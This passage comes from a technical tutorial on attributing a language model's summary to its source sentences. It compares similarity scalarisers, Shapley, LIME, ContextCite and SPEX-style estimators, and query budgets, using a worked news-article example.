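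| Scalarisers compared | XSUM, C-LIME | XSUM, L-SHAP | SQuAD, C-LIME | SQuAD, L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore and SUMM | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Sim and BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore and SUMM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Log Prob and each text-only scalariser | 0.43–0.58 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.44–0.47 |

BARTScore and SUMM are nearly interchangeable here, as expected, since their formulas are similar and use the same auxiliary model. Sim and BERTScore also agree closely on XSUM. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that testing one scalariser from each pair may be enough. But on SQuAD with C-LIME, BERTScore agrees with SUMM about as well as with Sim, so the pairing of Sim and BERTScore may depend on the task.

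Log Prob is the outlier in every column. Its lowest correlations on XSUM were with BARTScore (0.43) and SUMM (0.46). This is surprising because both used DistilBART as the auxiliary model, so the same network supplied the probabilities for all three measures. However, the network's input was the edited article for Log Prob and the new summary for the other two. If an edit changes the network's probabilities without changing the summary it generates, only Log Prob can detect the effect.

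This probably explains much of the disagreement. Many units in a long article do not change the summary when removed, so a text-only scalariser gives them equal or nearly equal values, while Log Prob still ranks them. Spearman's correlation counts the order of these minor units as well as that of the important ones.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between sets of scores, which depends mostly on the largest scores, and the results support this reading. On SQuAD with C-LIME, the cosine similarity between Log Prob and the text-only scalarisers was 0.82 to 0.86, even though the rank correlations were below 0.4. The answer to a SQuAD question often comes from one short span, and the scalarisers may agree on that span but order the rest differently. On XSUM the cosine similarity was only 0.58 to 0.72, so for summaries the disagreement seems to extend to units with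 large scores.

These correlations therefore matter less to a reader who wants only the top few sentences than to one who wants a complete ranking. Still, the XSUM figures are low enough to justify checking a second scalariser.

### Choosing a scalariser

Low agreement does not show which scalariser is better, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scored units from each article and measured how much the output changed, using Log Prob, BERTScore and SUMM in turn.

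As expected, scores generally did best when the same scalariser was used to produce and evaluate them, because each set of scores identifies the units that most affect its own scalariser. Scores from Log Prob also did well when evaluated with BERTScore or SUMM, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities whenever they are available.

They are less certain which scalariser to use when only the text is available. With Log Prob as the standard, BERTScore came closest, Sim was slightly behind and SUMM did worse. On XSUM with C-LIME, though, BERTScore and Sim had the same rank correlation with Log Prob to two decimal places, and on SQuAD no text-only scalariser had a clear lead. Participants in their user study also preferred explanations based on BERTScore to those based on Log Prob, so the explanations that match Log Prob most closely are not necessarily the ones readers find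 most convincing.

This evidence comes from two fairly small models with short outputs, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that investigators should explore different scalarisers for different tasks. For a text-only study of summaries, BERTScore is a reasonable first choice, with Log NLI as a check on changes of meaning. The two scalarisers often rank units similarly, with a correlation of 0.87 for C-LIME on XSUM, but they have different weaknesses.

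### Changes that a similarity score can miss

BERTScore is not very sensitive to changes in numbers. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it gave a similarity of 0.97 to two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20%. It also rated an increase of 4% as closer to 40% (0.9764) than to 3.56% (0.9639).

They attribute this to how BERTScore handles digits. The tokeniser splits "3.56" into separate pieces, so the model does not represent it as a single quantity. BERTScore then matches "4" with the similar-looking "40", and every other word in the sentence matches exactly.

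Huang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by changing amounts, percentages, dates and other figures in financial texts. In one test, they compared an original sentence with several altered versions and checked whether BERTScore ranked the numerically closest version above the furthest. It did so 92% of the time for random changes and 83% for rule-based changes, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal place. In a harder test, they compared changes across different sentences, and accuracy on the rule-based changes fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. A version of BERT with extra training on financial text did no better.

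The easier test is closer to attribution, because leave-one-out also compares every new summary with the same target. In that test, BERTScore can often distinguish a small numerical error from a large one, but the whole drop in score may be tiny. If one deletion changes "spring" to "autumn" and another only changes the phrasing, the second may get the higher importance score. Huang and colleagues tested different BERT models from the one in MExGen, so their exact values may not carry over.

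Negation causes a similar problem. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a measure for evaluating speech recognition, gives examples in which a transcript omits a single "not". BERTScore is still 0.9668 when the omission reverses a speaker's choice of flight, and 0.9866 when it reverses the reason for the choice. The case study does not include Sim, but a single vector for the whole summary may well have the same weakness.

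Log NLI should do better with both kinds of change, because a summary that says "autumn" does not entail one that says "spring". This expectation is based on its design, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it on altered dates or missing negations. ICX360 also includes a scalariser that checks whether a new response contradicts the original. Wei and colleagues built it for CELL, which searches for small prompt edits that change the response in a chosen way, but it would also suit a summary whose meaning has reversed.

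Log Prob responds to numbers and negations differently from embedding similarity. If an edit makes "autumn" the most likely word, the probability of "spring" will usually fall sharply, however similar the two words' embeddings are. But that fall affects only one token, so averaging over all the tokens in the summary reduces its effect on the score.

Scalarisers respond differently to changes in summary length. BERTScore's recall falls when content disappears, and its precision falls when content is added. BARTScore, in the direction that MExGen uses, responds mainly to lost content. Log Prob may not change when content is added. If the summariser writes the target sentence and then a second one, the target's tokens could be as probable as before. Log Prob would then change only if the investigator also scored the marker that ends the summary.

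Limits on output length can add to the problem. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, Monteiro Paes and colleagues stopped each new output at 1.5 times the target's token count. This saves computation, but the scalariser cannot measure anything the model would have written after that point.

Rewording can cause the opposite problem, where a scalariser outputs a large change even though the meaning is the same. Measures that count shared words are especially prone to this. Zhang and colleagues show that for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU, a standard word-overlap measure, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the right meaning. They designed BERTScore to handle such cases better.

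Log Prob, BARTScore and SUMM all measure the probability of the target's exact words, so rewording alone can lower them. This is useful for finding which sentences shaped the wording, but it adds noise when tracing facts, where Log NLI is a better fit.

Before using a scalariser, an investigator can test it for these weaknesses by editing the target summary by hand. The following variants would do for Mill Bridge.

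| Hand-edited summary | Change | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| "Mill Bridge is closed until spring after the discovery of cracks." | Same meaning, new words | Almost no drop |
| "Mill Bridge is shut until autumn after cracks were found." | Different date | A clear drop |
| "Mill Bridge is shut until spring after no cracks were found." | Added negation | A clear drop |
| "Mill Bridge is shut until spring." | Lost claim | A drop, if omissions matter |
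| The target, followed by "It was built in 1931." | Added claim | A drop, if additions matter |

To test a scalariser, the investigator writes two variants of a summary, one that rewords it without changing the facts and one that gets a date wrong. If the reworded variant scores lower, the scalariser is unsuitable for tracing facts. Testing a text-only scalariser this way requires no calls to the summariser.

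### Language models as judges

An investigator could also prompt a large language model to rate how similar the two summaries are. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) uses this method to compare claims. It argues that word-overlap measures fail on paraphrases and embedding measures have difficulty with negation, and that a language model could avoid both problems because it uses more of the context.

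That is a good reason to try a judge, but weak evidence for using one as a scalariser. For attribution, the judge must rate many slightly different summaries consistently enough to rank the source sentences whose perturbation produced them, which is harder than recognising that two texts differ. If it gives several new summaries the same rating, the corresponding sentences will tie. If its rating changes when the investigator repeats the prompt, the scores will include that variation.

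A judge also adds a call to a large model for every edited copy, which could double the number of calls. It makes more sense to use the judge on a few cases, such as those where BERTScore and Log NLI disagree. The investigator should first run the judge several times on each hand-edited summary, and keep the prompt and model version fixed throughout the study.

Narrow questions are probably safer than a general rating. A question such as "Does this summary say that the bridge will stay shut until spring?" has a definite answer that a person can check.

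### Scoring one claim

Readers often want to know where one statement in a summary came from. A whole-summary score may not show this, because it combines the effects on every statement.

The target summary for Mill Bridge makes three claims: the bridge is Mill Bridge, it is shut until spring, and someone found cracks. The new summaries in the first section's table show which claims remained after each deletion.

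| Sentence removed | Names Mill Bridge | Shut until spring | Cracks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| s2 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| s3, s4 or s5 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

For the whole summary, s2 ranked first with 0.4 and s1 second with 0.2. For the name alone, s1 ranks first and s2 has no effect. For the closure, no sentence has an effect, because s3 and s5 can replace each other. A reader who saw only the whole-summary scores would miss this last result and might assume that s2 was the source of the closure, although s2 doesn't mention a closure.

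With log-probability access, the investigator can average over only the tokens that state the claim:

Log Prob for a claim = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The sum now covers only the claim's m tokens. In the four-token example, lowering the probability of "spring" from 0.1 to 0.01 produced a drop of 0.576 for the whole summary. If the claim is the reopening date and "spring" is its only token, the drop is 2.303.

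Suppose a second edit leaves "spring" at 0.1 but lowers "Bridge" from 0.5 to 0.02. The whole-summary drop is then 0.805, so the second edit ranks above the first. The ranking reverses if only the date is scored, because the first edit still scores 2.303 and the second scores zero.

Under Log Prob, if each token in the summary belongs to exactly one claim, the whole-summary score is the average of the claim scores, weighted by each claim's share of the tokens. A twenty-word claim therefore counts for more than a three-word one, even if the shorter claim matters more to the reader.

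Long summaries make this worse. In a 100-token summary, the same fall in the probability of "spring" would lower the mean by only 0.023. Dividing by 100 does not change the ranking by itself, but small changes in wording elsewhere can add up to more than 0.023. *Excision Score* (2025) describes a similar effect in word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE. If two texts differ in one fixed part, their scores approach a perfect match as the text they share grows.

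Some tools can score part of an output instead of the whole. ContextCite can score a single generated statement, and PartitionSHAP gives each input span a separate score for every output token. To score a claim with PartitionSHAP, an investigator can add the scores for the claim's tokens, because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* scores a single word, testing which nationality in the sentence "I know many people who are [target]" makes a model most likely to produce "vodka" in the next sentence.

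Teacher forcing can hide a claim's source if the summary states the claim more than once. Suppose a longer summary mentions the cracks in its first and third sentences. When the investigator scores the third sentence, the model is already conditioned on the first, so deleting s2 may have little effect. Scoring the first mention instead avoids this problem.

With text-only access, an investigator can use an NLI model to check each claim separately. The new summary is the premise, and the hypothesis is the claim written as a complete sentence, such as "Mill Bridge is shut until spring". The log-odds of entailment measure whether the new summary still makes the claim, and should be much less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the summary. The reverse direction is unsuitable because a single claim cannot be expected to entail a whole summary.

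Each claim needs to make sense by itself. "It will stay shut until spring" does not identify the bridge, so it could pass the check even if the new summary were about another bridge. The investigator should also separate facts that could come from different sentences. "Mill Bridge is shut because of cracks" combines the closure, the cracks and the causal link between them, so a low value would not show which of these the new summary had lost.

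The investigator can generate one new summary for each edited copy and test every claim against it. Each additional claim adds only runs of the smaller NLI model.

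## Estimating scores from the model's answers

Once the scalariser assigns a value to every edited copy, an estimator turns these values into one score per sentence. Leave-one-out is the simplest estimator. The others delete several sentences at a time and differ in which sets they delete and how they average the results. These choices can determine whether a sentence appears to matter.

The Mill Bridge article can show why, if its values follow a simple invented rule. An empty article has a value of 0.2. Keeping s2, which reports the cracks, adds 0.5. Keeping s3, s5 or both adds 0.3, because both sentences report the closure until spring. The full article therefore has a value of 1. Unlike in the first Mill Bridge table, the bridge's name adds nothing, so s1 and s4 have no effect.

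In the formulas, V(A) is the value after deleting the sentences in set A, and d is the number of sentences. For example, V(s3) is 1 and V(s3, s5) is 0.7.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Leave-one-out compares the unedited article with each copy that lacks one sentence:

score(i) = V(nothing deleted) − V(i)

Deleting one sentence at a time gives s2 a score of 0.5 and every other sentence zero. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that sentence alone. But the scores add up to 0.5, while the whole article raises the value by 0.8. The remaining 0.3 comes from the closure, which no single deletion removes.

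Leave-one-out makes the opposite mistake when a claim depends on two sentences together. Suppose a different summary includes the claim that Mill Bridge has cracked supports, and this claim adds 0.4 only if the article contains both s1, which names the bridge, and s2, which mentions the cracks. Deleting either sentence removes the whole 0.4, so each sentence scores 0.4. The two scores total 0.8, twice what the claim adds.

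### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value corrects both mistakes by adding the sentences to an empty article in every possible order and averaging each sentence's contribution. In the order s4, s3, s1, s5, s2, adding s3 raises the article's value by 0.3 and adding s2 raises it by 0.5. Sentence s5 adds nothing because s3 is already there. In half of all orders, s5 comes before s3 and gets the 0.3 instead, so each averages 0.15. In the example of the cracked supports, s1 and s2 would get 0.2 each.

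The same average in terms of deletions is:

score(i) = (1/d) × Σ [V(A) − V(A and i)] / C(d − 1, |A|)

The sum runs over all sets A of the other sentences, |A| is the number of sentences in A, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula averages the drop from deleting sentence i over all sets of the same size, then averages the results over all sizes.

For s3, the drop is zero unless A contains s5. One in four of the one-sentence sets contains s5, so the average drop for that size is 0.075. It rises to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.3 for sets of two, three and four sentences. The mean of these four averages and the zero for the empty set is 0.15.

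Kernel SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee based on regression, reaches the same scores by fitting a linear model. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues give it, the weight of a copy that keeps m of the d sentences is:

weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, m) × m × (d − m))

For five sentences, the weight is 0.2 for copies that keep one or four sentences and about 0.067 for copies that keep two or three. The formula divides by zero for the full and the empty article, so the fit has to match the model's values for those two exactly, which makes the scores add up to 0.8.

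Many of the copies used to compute Shapley values contain only a few sentences, and one contains none. A language model asked to summarise an empty article may refuse or invent a story, and its response then becomes the baseline for every score. An investigator should read that response before using Shapley values.

### Fitting a linear model

LIME's regression chooses an intercept b and scores w₁ to w_d that minimise:

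Σ weight × (V − b − w₁z₁ − … − w_d z_d)² + penalty

The sum runs over the copies, and zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps unit i and 0 otherwise. The default penalty, a small multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients, has little effect when there are thousands of copies.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the standard implementation makes each copy by first picking the number of words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picking a random set of that size. The units are distinct words, so deleting "good" removes it everywhere in the text. Repetition is therefore less of a problem for word scores, as long as the wording is the same. Sentences s3 and s5 repeat a fact in different words, so deleting one does not automatically delete the other.

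The weight depends only on t, the share of units deleted:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. With five units, the weight is 0.91 for one deletion, 0.67 for two, 0.34 for three and 0.09 for four.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that with enough copies the coefficients settle near fixed values, which depend on the model, the text and the bandwidth. The number of copies their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so it is not useful for choosing how many to use in practice. For a very wide bandwidth and a long text, the fixed value for a word is roughly proportional to the difference between the model's average output when that word is present and the mean of the corresponding averages for the other words.

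The limit is also additive, so if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its LIME scores in the limit are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau use this to analyse rules based on which words are present, such as a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave high scores to these three words, with "food" the highest, and scores near zero to the rest. Over 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the scores closely matched the theory.

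The closure in the Mill Bridge article follows the same kind of rule. "Keeps s3 or s5" equals "keeps s3" plus "keeps s5" minus "keeps both". For a rule that depends on one unit, LIME gives that unit 1 and the others 0. For "keeps both", with five units and the default bandwidth, the limit is 0.654 for s3 and s5 and −0.044 for the others. Sentence s3 therefore scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.654), or 0.104. Sentences s1 and s4 score 0.013 although they have no effect, and s2 scores 0.513.

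These numbers depend on a bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau say there is no known principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. In the Mill Bridge article, an unlimited bandwidth would raise the scores of s3 and s5 from 0.104 to 0.165. Mardaoui and Garreau's detailed results are for decision trees and linear models, so they show how LIME handles a known rule but not what rule a neural summariser follows.

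### Staying close to the original

C-LIME, the version of LIME in MExGen, deletes at most K units at a time, where K is 2 or 3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace LIME's weights with a simpler scheme, in which each number of deletions from 0 to K gets the same total weight, split equally among the copies with that many deletions. They also drop LIME's penalty so that every unit gets a score and can be ranked.

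With K = 2, the Mill Bridge article has sixteen possible copies. The unedited article has a weight of 1, each of the five copies missing one sentence has a weight of 0.2, and each of the ten copies missing two sentences has a weight of 0.1. Fitting a linear model with an intercept gives coefficients of −0.009 for s1 and s4, 0.491 for s2, and 0.051 for s3 and s5.

C-LIME detects the closure because one of the sixteen copies omits both s3 and s5. The closure is missing only from that copy, so s3 and s5 score just 0.06 above s1 and s4. The small negative scores for s1 and s4 arise because a linear model cannot represent a rule in which either s3 or s5 is enough, and the least-squares fit spreads part of the error over sentences that have no effect. They do not mean that s1 and s4 made the summary less likely.

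The gap of 0.06 shrinks in longer articles. If C-LIME uses every set of up to two deletions, the gap for an article of d sentences is 0.3 × 2 / (3d − 5), or about 0.007 for 31 sentences. If C-LIME samples the pairs instead, it may never delete s3 and s5 together, and then the gap disappears. The Shapley values of s3 and s5 would still be 0.15, however many irrelevant sentences the article had.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for C-LIME that has no intercept. Leaving the intercept out of the Mill Bridge fit adds about 0.103 to every score, because the baseline of 0.2 is then fitted through the five sentence scores. The ranking and the gaps between scores stay the same, but s1 and s4 appear to have a moderate effect. Anyone who reports the size of C-LIME scores should say whether the fit had an intercept.

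### Cheaper versions of Shapley values

L-SHAP reduces the number of copies by assuming that a unit interacts mainly with its neighbours. It looks only at a window of M units on either side of the unit it is scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add a second limit, which is that L-SHAP deletes at most K of these neighbours at once:

score(i) = 1/(K + 1) × Σ [V(A) − V(A and i)] / C(w, |A|)

Here w is the number of neighbours in the window, and the sum runs over all sets A of up to K neighbours. If the window covers the whole article and K is d − 1, the formula gives the exact Shapley value.

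With M = 2 and K = 2, the neighbours of s3 are s1, s2, s4 and s5. The average drop from deleting s3 is 0 when its neighbours are all present, 0.075 when one is missing and 0.15 when two are missing, so its score is the mean of the three, 0.075. These three averages are the first three terms of its Shapley value. L-SHAP leaves out the two largest terms, which come from copies with more sentences missing.

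Sentence s5 is at the end of the article and has only two neighbours, s3 and s4. When neither is missing, the drop is 0. When one is missing, it is s3 half of the time, so the average drop is 0.15. When both are missing, the drop is 0.3. The score of s5 is the mean of these three values, 0.15, which is twice the score of s3.

The two sentences have the same effect under the rule, so this difference comes only from their positions. If the window covered the whole article and K stayed at 2, both would score 0.075. With M = 1, s3 and s5 are outside each other's windows, so no copy lacks both and they score zero, as with leave-one-out. News stories often mention the main event near the top and again much later, so a small window is a poor choice for whole sentences. It makes more sense for phrases within a sentence, where dependent phrases are usually close together.

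With M = 1 and K = 2, the first and last units of a text have only one neighbour, so there are only two set sizes to average. The formula as written still divides by three, which understates these units' scores by a third. The code should divide by the number of set sizes available.

PartitionSHAP needs fewer copies because it groups the tokens into a tree of nested spans. It divides the credit between the two halves of the text, then divides each half's credit further down the tree. The results are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. If it splits the Mill Bridge article all the way down to sentences, s3 and s5 get 0.15 each whatever the shape of the tree, because the sentence whose group comes first in an order gets the 0.3, and each group comes first in half of the orders.

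On long inputs, PartitionSHAP usually reaches its query limit before it has fully split the tree, so the tokens in an unsplit span share its score equally. Suppose it stops at a span that covers s3, s4 and s5, and every word is one token. The span has 24 words and a total score of 0.3, so each word gets 0.0125. Adding up the word scores in each sentence gives 0.125 for s3, 0.0625 for s4 and 0.1125 for s5. s4, which gives the year of construction, now has a positive score only because it is between two sentences that report the closure.

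### ContextCite's random halves

ContextCite also fits a linear model, but it samples much more widely than C-LIME. It keeps or deletes each sentence independently with equal probability, so a typical copy lacks about half of the article. It weights all copies equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result a global model because it approximates the summariser's behaviour over all possible deletions, whereas C-LIME's local model covers only nearly complete articles.

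The procedure has four steps.

1. Make n random copies of the article.
2. For each copy, compute p, the probability that the model gives to the original statement. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Convert p to log-odds. A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, but a linear model can predict any number, and so can log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The coefficients are the scores.

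LASSO sets small coefficients to exactly zero. This suits the finding that few sentences matter to any one statement, and it lets ContextCite use fewer copies than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 copies of a text with 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so the linear model fitted well.

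Step 2 requires access to log-probabilities. An investigator with text-only access could fit the same regression to BERTScore or Log NLI, but this would differ from the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested.

If we treat the invented values for the Mill Bridge article as log-odds, the regression with many copies and no penalty gives scores of 0.5 for s2 and 0.15 each for s3 and s5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the LASSO in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, with a penalty strength of 0.01. If the indicators are plain zeros and ones, each has a variance of 0.25, and the penalty lowers every score by 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04. The scores are then 0.46 for s2 and 0.11 each for s3 and s5.

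### The same article under every estimator

The table gives the scores for all five sentences. The rows for LIME and ContextCite assume so many copies that sampling has no effect.

| Estimator | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.013 | 0.513 | 0.104 | 0.013 | 0.104 |
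| C-LIME, up to two deletions | −0.009 | 0.491 | 0.051 | −0.009 | 0.051 |
| L-SHAP, M = 2, K = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 |
| L-SHAP, M = 1, K = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PartitionSHAP, fully split | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| PartitionSHAP, stopped at s3–s5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| ContextCite, no penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| ContextCite, penalty 0.01 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

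Every estimator ranks s2 first with about the same score, because the effect of s2 does not depend on the other sentences. An investigator who wants only the most influential sentence could use any of them here. Their scores differ on the closure, mostly because some methods delete s3 and s5 together more often than others. Leave-one-out never deletes both, C-LIME rarely does, and the full Shapley value often does.

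The table also shows why a fair comparison requires naming the estimator as well as the scalariser. C-LIME gives a score of 0.051 and Shapley values give 0.15 for the same summariser, article and rule.

### Facts that appear more than twice

Shapley values and ContextCite agree on the Mill Bridge article only because the closure appears twice. If r sentences state the closure and any one of them is enough, the Shapley value divides the 0.3 equally, so each sentence gets 0.3 / r. ContextCite credits a sentence only in copies where all the other mentions are missing, and the probability of this halves with every extra mention.

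| Sentences stating the closure | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | ContextCite, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |

With four mentions, each ContextCite score is below 0.04, the amount the penalty removes, so all four sentences would get zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model may fail in cases like this, where many sources contain the same information, because the response would change only if all of them were missing. They therefore propose setting aside some perturbed copies of the text and checking whether the scores predict the values for those copies.

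That check is worth making, but a model can fit well overall and still represent one fact badly. On the Mill Bridge article, ContextCite's linear model without a penalty predicts 1.075 for the full article, where the true value is 1. It predicts 0.925 when s3 is missing, where the true value is still 1, and 0.775 when both s3 and s5 are missing, where it is 0.7. Every prediction is wrong by 0.075, yet the model explains 93% of the variation over the 32 possible copies, because most of that variation comes from s2.

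### Estimating interactions directly

An interaction is an effect that depends on several sentences jointly. For two sentences, four values are enough to measure it:

interaction(i, j) = V(nothing deleted) − V(i) − V(j) + V(i, j)

For s3 and s5 this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.7, or −0.3. A negative interaction indicates that the sentences can replace each other, and a positive one indicates that the summariser needs both, as with the name and the cracks. A list of single scores can't show this difference, because two sentences with Shapley values of 0.15 might be alternatives, or each might be useless without the other.

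Testing every pair of sentences is feasible for a short article, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size. An article of 31 sentences has 465 pairs and 4,495 sets of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In its opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together.

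SPEX writes the value as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of sentences. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. The Mill Bridge rule has 32 possible terms, and only five of them are not zero:

- The constant is 0.675, which is the average value over all copies.
- The term for s2 adds 0.25 if the copy keeps s2 and subtracts 0.25 if it does not.
- The terms for s3 and s5 work in the same way, with 0.075 each.
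- The term for s3 and s5 together adds 0.075 if the copy keeps exactly one of them, and subtracts 0.075 if it keeps both or neither.

The last term is the error of 0.075 in ContextCite's linear model, which has no place for it.

SPEX plans its deletions so that it can find the large terms without trying every set. The copies divide the terms into groups whose totals SPEX can compute. Because few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. SPEX then makes more copies, switching certain sentences from kept to deleted or back. Whether a group's total changes sign depends on which sentences belong to its large term, so the pattern of signs identifies those sentences. Kang and colleagues took this pattern from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels, so the method can tolerate some noise in the values. After finding a term, SPEX subtracts it and searches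 the remaining groups again.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) need only about a tenth as many queries because they also assume that a large interaction comes with large terms for its smaller subsets, as the pair of s3 and s5 comes with a term for each sentence. They tested this assumption on 20 inputs from a film-review classifier and a model that matches images with captions. For each input, they listed the largest terms and checked whether the subsets formed by removing one member from a listed term were also on the list. On average, over 80% of these subsets were.

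ProxySPEX makes random copies and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the values. Trees are good at learning interactions that build up in this way. The method then converts the trees into Fourier terms without more queries, keeps about 200 of the largest, and may refit their sizes by regression. It can calculate Shapley values and other common scores from these terms by formula. It can also search for the set of sentences whose joint deletion should change the output most. When sentences repeat each other, this search is more reliable than combining the highest single scores.

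Published tests of both methods use sentences as units and questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. These tests calculate the value from the probability of the original answer. Kang and colleagues mention embedding similarity and BERTScore as alternatives, so the methods could in principle work with access only to the model's text. But neither paper includes a test on summaries, and a summary may well involve more redundancy than the answer to a question written to need two facts.

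Kang and colleagues also checked how many sentences in SPEX's top interactions had been marked by human annotators as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions whether this comparison tests the interactions. The annotations list the necessary sentences but don't record how they combine, which is what an interaction describes. Annotators would mark both s3 and s5 whether the summariser needed both or could use either one. The review also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets.

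Interactions probably matter more for small units. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of deletions less well for words than for sentences. They suggest that words depend on each other more strongly, which would make a linear model less accurate, though they also note that a statement may depend on many more words than sentences.

### Predicting scores without new queries

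All these estimators query the summariser again for each article. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* proposes training a separate network on many prompts and responses from the target model. The trained network can then score a new article without querying the target model.

A surrogate model first learns to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, including pairs made from parts of each. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences so that, according to the surrogate, the selected sentences fit the chosen part of the response well and the rest fit it badly. A penalty keeps the selection short.

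On the Mill Bridge article, an interpreter of this kind would have a reason to select both s3 and s5, because omitting either one from the selection would leave behind a sentence that fits the closure. That would avoid the zeros of leave-one-out. But the interpreter would select them for how well they match the statement, without measuring what this summariser does when they are missing. The paper describes its approach as observational, not causal. Its output is therefore closer to a prediction of influence than a measurement, and partly resembles a search for support, so an investigator should confirm important cases by deleting the sentences.

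### Matching the estimator to the question

Leave-one-out is the right choice for questions about a single edit, such as whether the summary would change if a lawyer struck out one paragraph. It is also a sensible first pass for any study, although sentences that each score zero may not be safe to remove together.

Shapley values suit questions about sharing credit, for example when several authors contributed passages to a report and want to know how much each shaped the summary. Equivalent sentences get equal scores, and the scores add up to the whole change in value. With up to about ten units, such as the paragraphs of a short report, an investigator can compute the values exactly from at most 1,024 copies. Their main drawback is that they depend on how the summariser handles nearly empty articles.

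For a long article and a single statement, ContextCite is a good choice if the model provides log-probabilities and few sentences are likely to matter. C-LIME works with text-only access. It keeps the copies close to ordinary articles and ranks strong, independent sentences well, but it gives repeated ones low scores. L-SHAP is better suited to phrases. SPEX and ProxySPEX are worth their extra queries for studying how sentences combine, and ProxySPEX is the better one to try first because it needs fewer queries.

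For most studies of summaries, checking directly for repeated facts will be more useful than a more elaborate estimator. After running leave-one-out, the investigator lists the summary's claims and uses an NLI model to find every source sentence that states each one. The entailment threshold should be low, since s3 mentions only "the bridge" and would not strictly entail a claim about Mill Bridge. The investigator then deletes all the sentences for one claim at once. For the closure, this takes one extra copy of the source with s3 and s5 removed, and the investigator can report the drop of 0.3 for the pair next to the zeros for each sentence alone.

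## Setting the query budget and measuring random variation

An investigator can use a limited number of calls to test more edits or to repeat the same edits and see how much the summaries vary. Without repeats, a sentence may seem important only because the summariser happened to word the summary differently that time.

### Counting the calls

Suppose a news article has 32 sentences, and each call sends about 1,200 tokens. The table gives the number of edited inputs for several methods. One more call produces the target summary.

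| Method | Edited inputs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on sentences | 32 |
| L-SHAP on sentences, M = 2, K = 2 | 266 |
| C-LIME on sentences, ten per unit | 320 |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 4.3 billion |
| Leave-one-out, then C-LIME on a mix of sentences and phrases, five per unit | 352 |

At one call per second, the exact Shapley values would take about 136 years.

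The last row adds a round of refinement. After leave-one-out scores the 32 sentences, the investigator splits the top eight into five phrases each. These 40 phrases and the 24 remaining sentences make 64 units, which take 320 more calls at five copies per unit. Splitting all 32 sentences would give 160 phrases and take 800 calls at the same rate.

The 352 calls use about 422,000 input tokens, which cost 42 cents at an illustrative price of $1 per million. If each summary has 100 tokens and output costs $5 per million, the summaries add 18 cents. A thousand such articles would cost about $600, and querying every edit five times would raise this to about $3,000. The actual cost of a study depends on the provider's current prices and on whether it also charges for tokens that a reasoning model writes before the summary.

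### The settings used in MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose different budgets for small and large models. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, C-LIME used ten copies per unit at each level and deleted up to three units at once, or up to two when scoring SQuAD sentences. For DistilBART, refinement split at most three sentences. In the 32-sentence example, the second round would then have 44 units, and the total would be up to 760 calls.

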